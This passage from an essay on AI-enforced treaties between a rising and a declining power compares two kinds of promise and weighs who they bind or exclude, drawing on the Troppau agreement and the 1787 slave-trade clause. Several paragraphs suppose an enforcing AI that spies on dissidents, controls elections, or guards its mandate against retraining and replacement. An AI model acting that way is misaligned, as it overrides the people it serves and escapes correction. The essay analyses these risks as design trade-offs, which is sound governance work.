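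But a small change in wording can make a big difference. Suppose state A, the rising power, makes one of two promises to state B.

| | "Do not attack state B" | "Preserve state B's present government" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Everyone in B, from an attack by A | B's rulers, including from their own people |
| What change does it block? | Conquest by A, but also armed rescue | Revolution, and possibly elections and reform |
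| Who could lift it? | B's government, ideally with its people's consent | B's rulers, who benefit from it |

A's AI can keep the first promise by doing nothing. B's people could vote out their government, overthrow it or adopt a new religion without involving A. The promise is harder to apply when it is unclear what counts as "state B". If B splits in a civil war, the AI has to know whether both halves are protected. If B's people want to join A, a rule that treated every transfer of territory as conquest would stop them. The treaty should therefore specify how they can consent, for example through a referendum with foreign observers.

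The first promise would also prevent A from using force to stop a massacre in B. The two states could add an exception for this, but a dominant state might use it as a pretext for invasion. Requiring approval from an outside body that A could not control would be safer, though that body might act too late.

The second promise requires A's AI to act and sets no clear limit on what it may do. The AI might have to spy on B's dissidents or send troops against them. In 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Troppau to act against revolutions in Europe, and the next year an Austrian army restored the absolute rule of the king of Naples. Their cooperation broke down over the following decades as their interests diverged. AI systems built to keep such an agreement might never stop cooperating, and B's people could then be unable to change their government for as long as the binding lasted.

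B's negotiator may well prefer the second promise. An autocrat could also get something close to it by asking for a broad definition of "attack" in the first. Sabotage and serious cyberattacks belong in the definition, but the autocrat might add foreign news broadcasts, money for opposition parties or shelter for exiles, which threaten the ruler more than the country. Limiting the definition to force and other acts that do comparable damage would keep the promise narrow.

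Its enforcement could still be broad. An AI that had to *ensure* that nobody in A ever attacked B would have reason to control anything that might lead to an attack, including A's elections. So would an AI that had to protect its promise from retraining, replacement and secret armies. An AI that only had to refuse to take part in an attack would need much less power over society, especially if a separate checker controlled the weapons. But people could then more easily build forces outside the AI's control. The two states therefore have to choose between a binding that is very hard to escape and one that interferes little with the rest of politics.

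### People with no seat at the bargain

Forethought argues for early deals partly on the premise that they hurt nobody else, but deals between governments often do. The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 promised slaveholding states that Congress would not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and they barred amending that clause before then. The promise helped win Southern support for the Constitution, but the people traders shipped to America before the ban had no say in it. Congress passed the ban in 1807, and it took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed. If the promise had had no end date and an AI had enforced it, the trade might have stayed legal for as long as any slave state objected.

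Third countries are the most obvious outsiders to a modern bargain. The running example treats the two powers as entitled to divide the disputed good, but that good might be a weaker neighbor's land. A treaty could cover only what the two parties already own and let other countries complain to an arbiter. As with an escape clause, the arbiter should be able to suspend payments between the parties but not the ban on conquest.

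B's citizens may have no real say either, if their government does not represent them. A ban on conquest would still protect them from war, but payments would go to their rulers, who could spend the money on police. Few declining powers would accept outside control over how they spent it. This is a reason to promise security and access to resources instead of cash where possible.

Future generations in A would be bound by a promise they never made. Many of them would be better off than if their ancestors had fought. But those born long after the danger had passed might still be making payments that were no longer needed to keep the peace, which is a further reason to give the payments an end date.

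The governing AI might have interests of its own. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that constantly resetting and testing minds to keep them loyal would be a severe ethical problem if the minds were human, and that AI systems may matter morally too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it may be possible to design systems that such treatment would not harm. Two states that wanted to keep the same AI in charge for centuries would have reason to investigate this before making the AI impossible to change.
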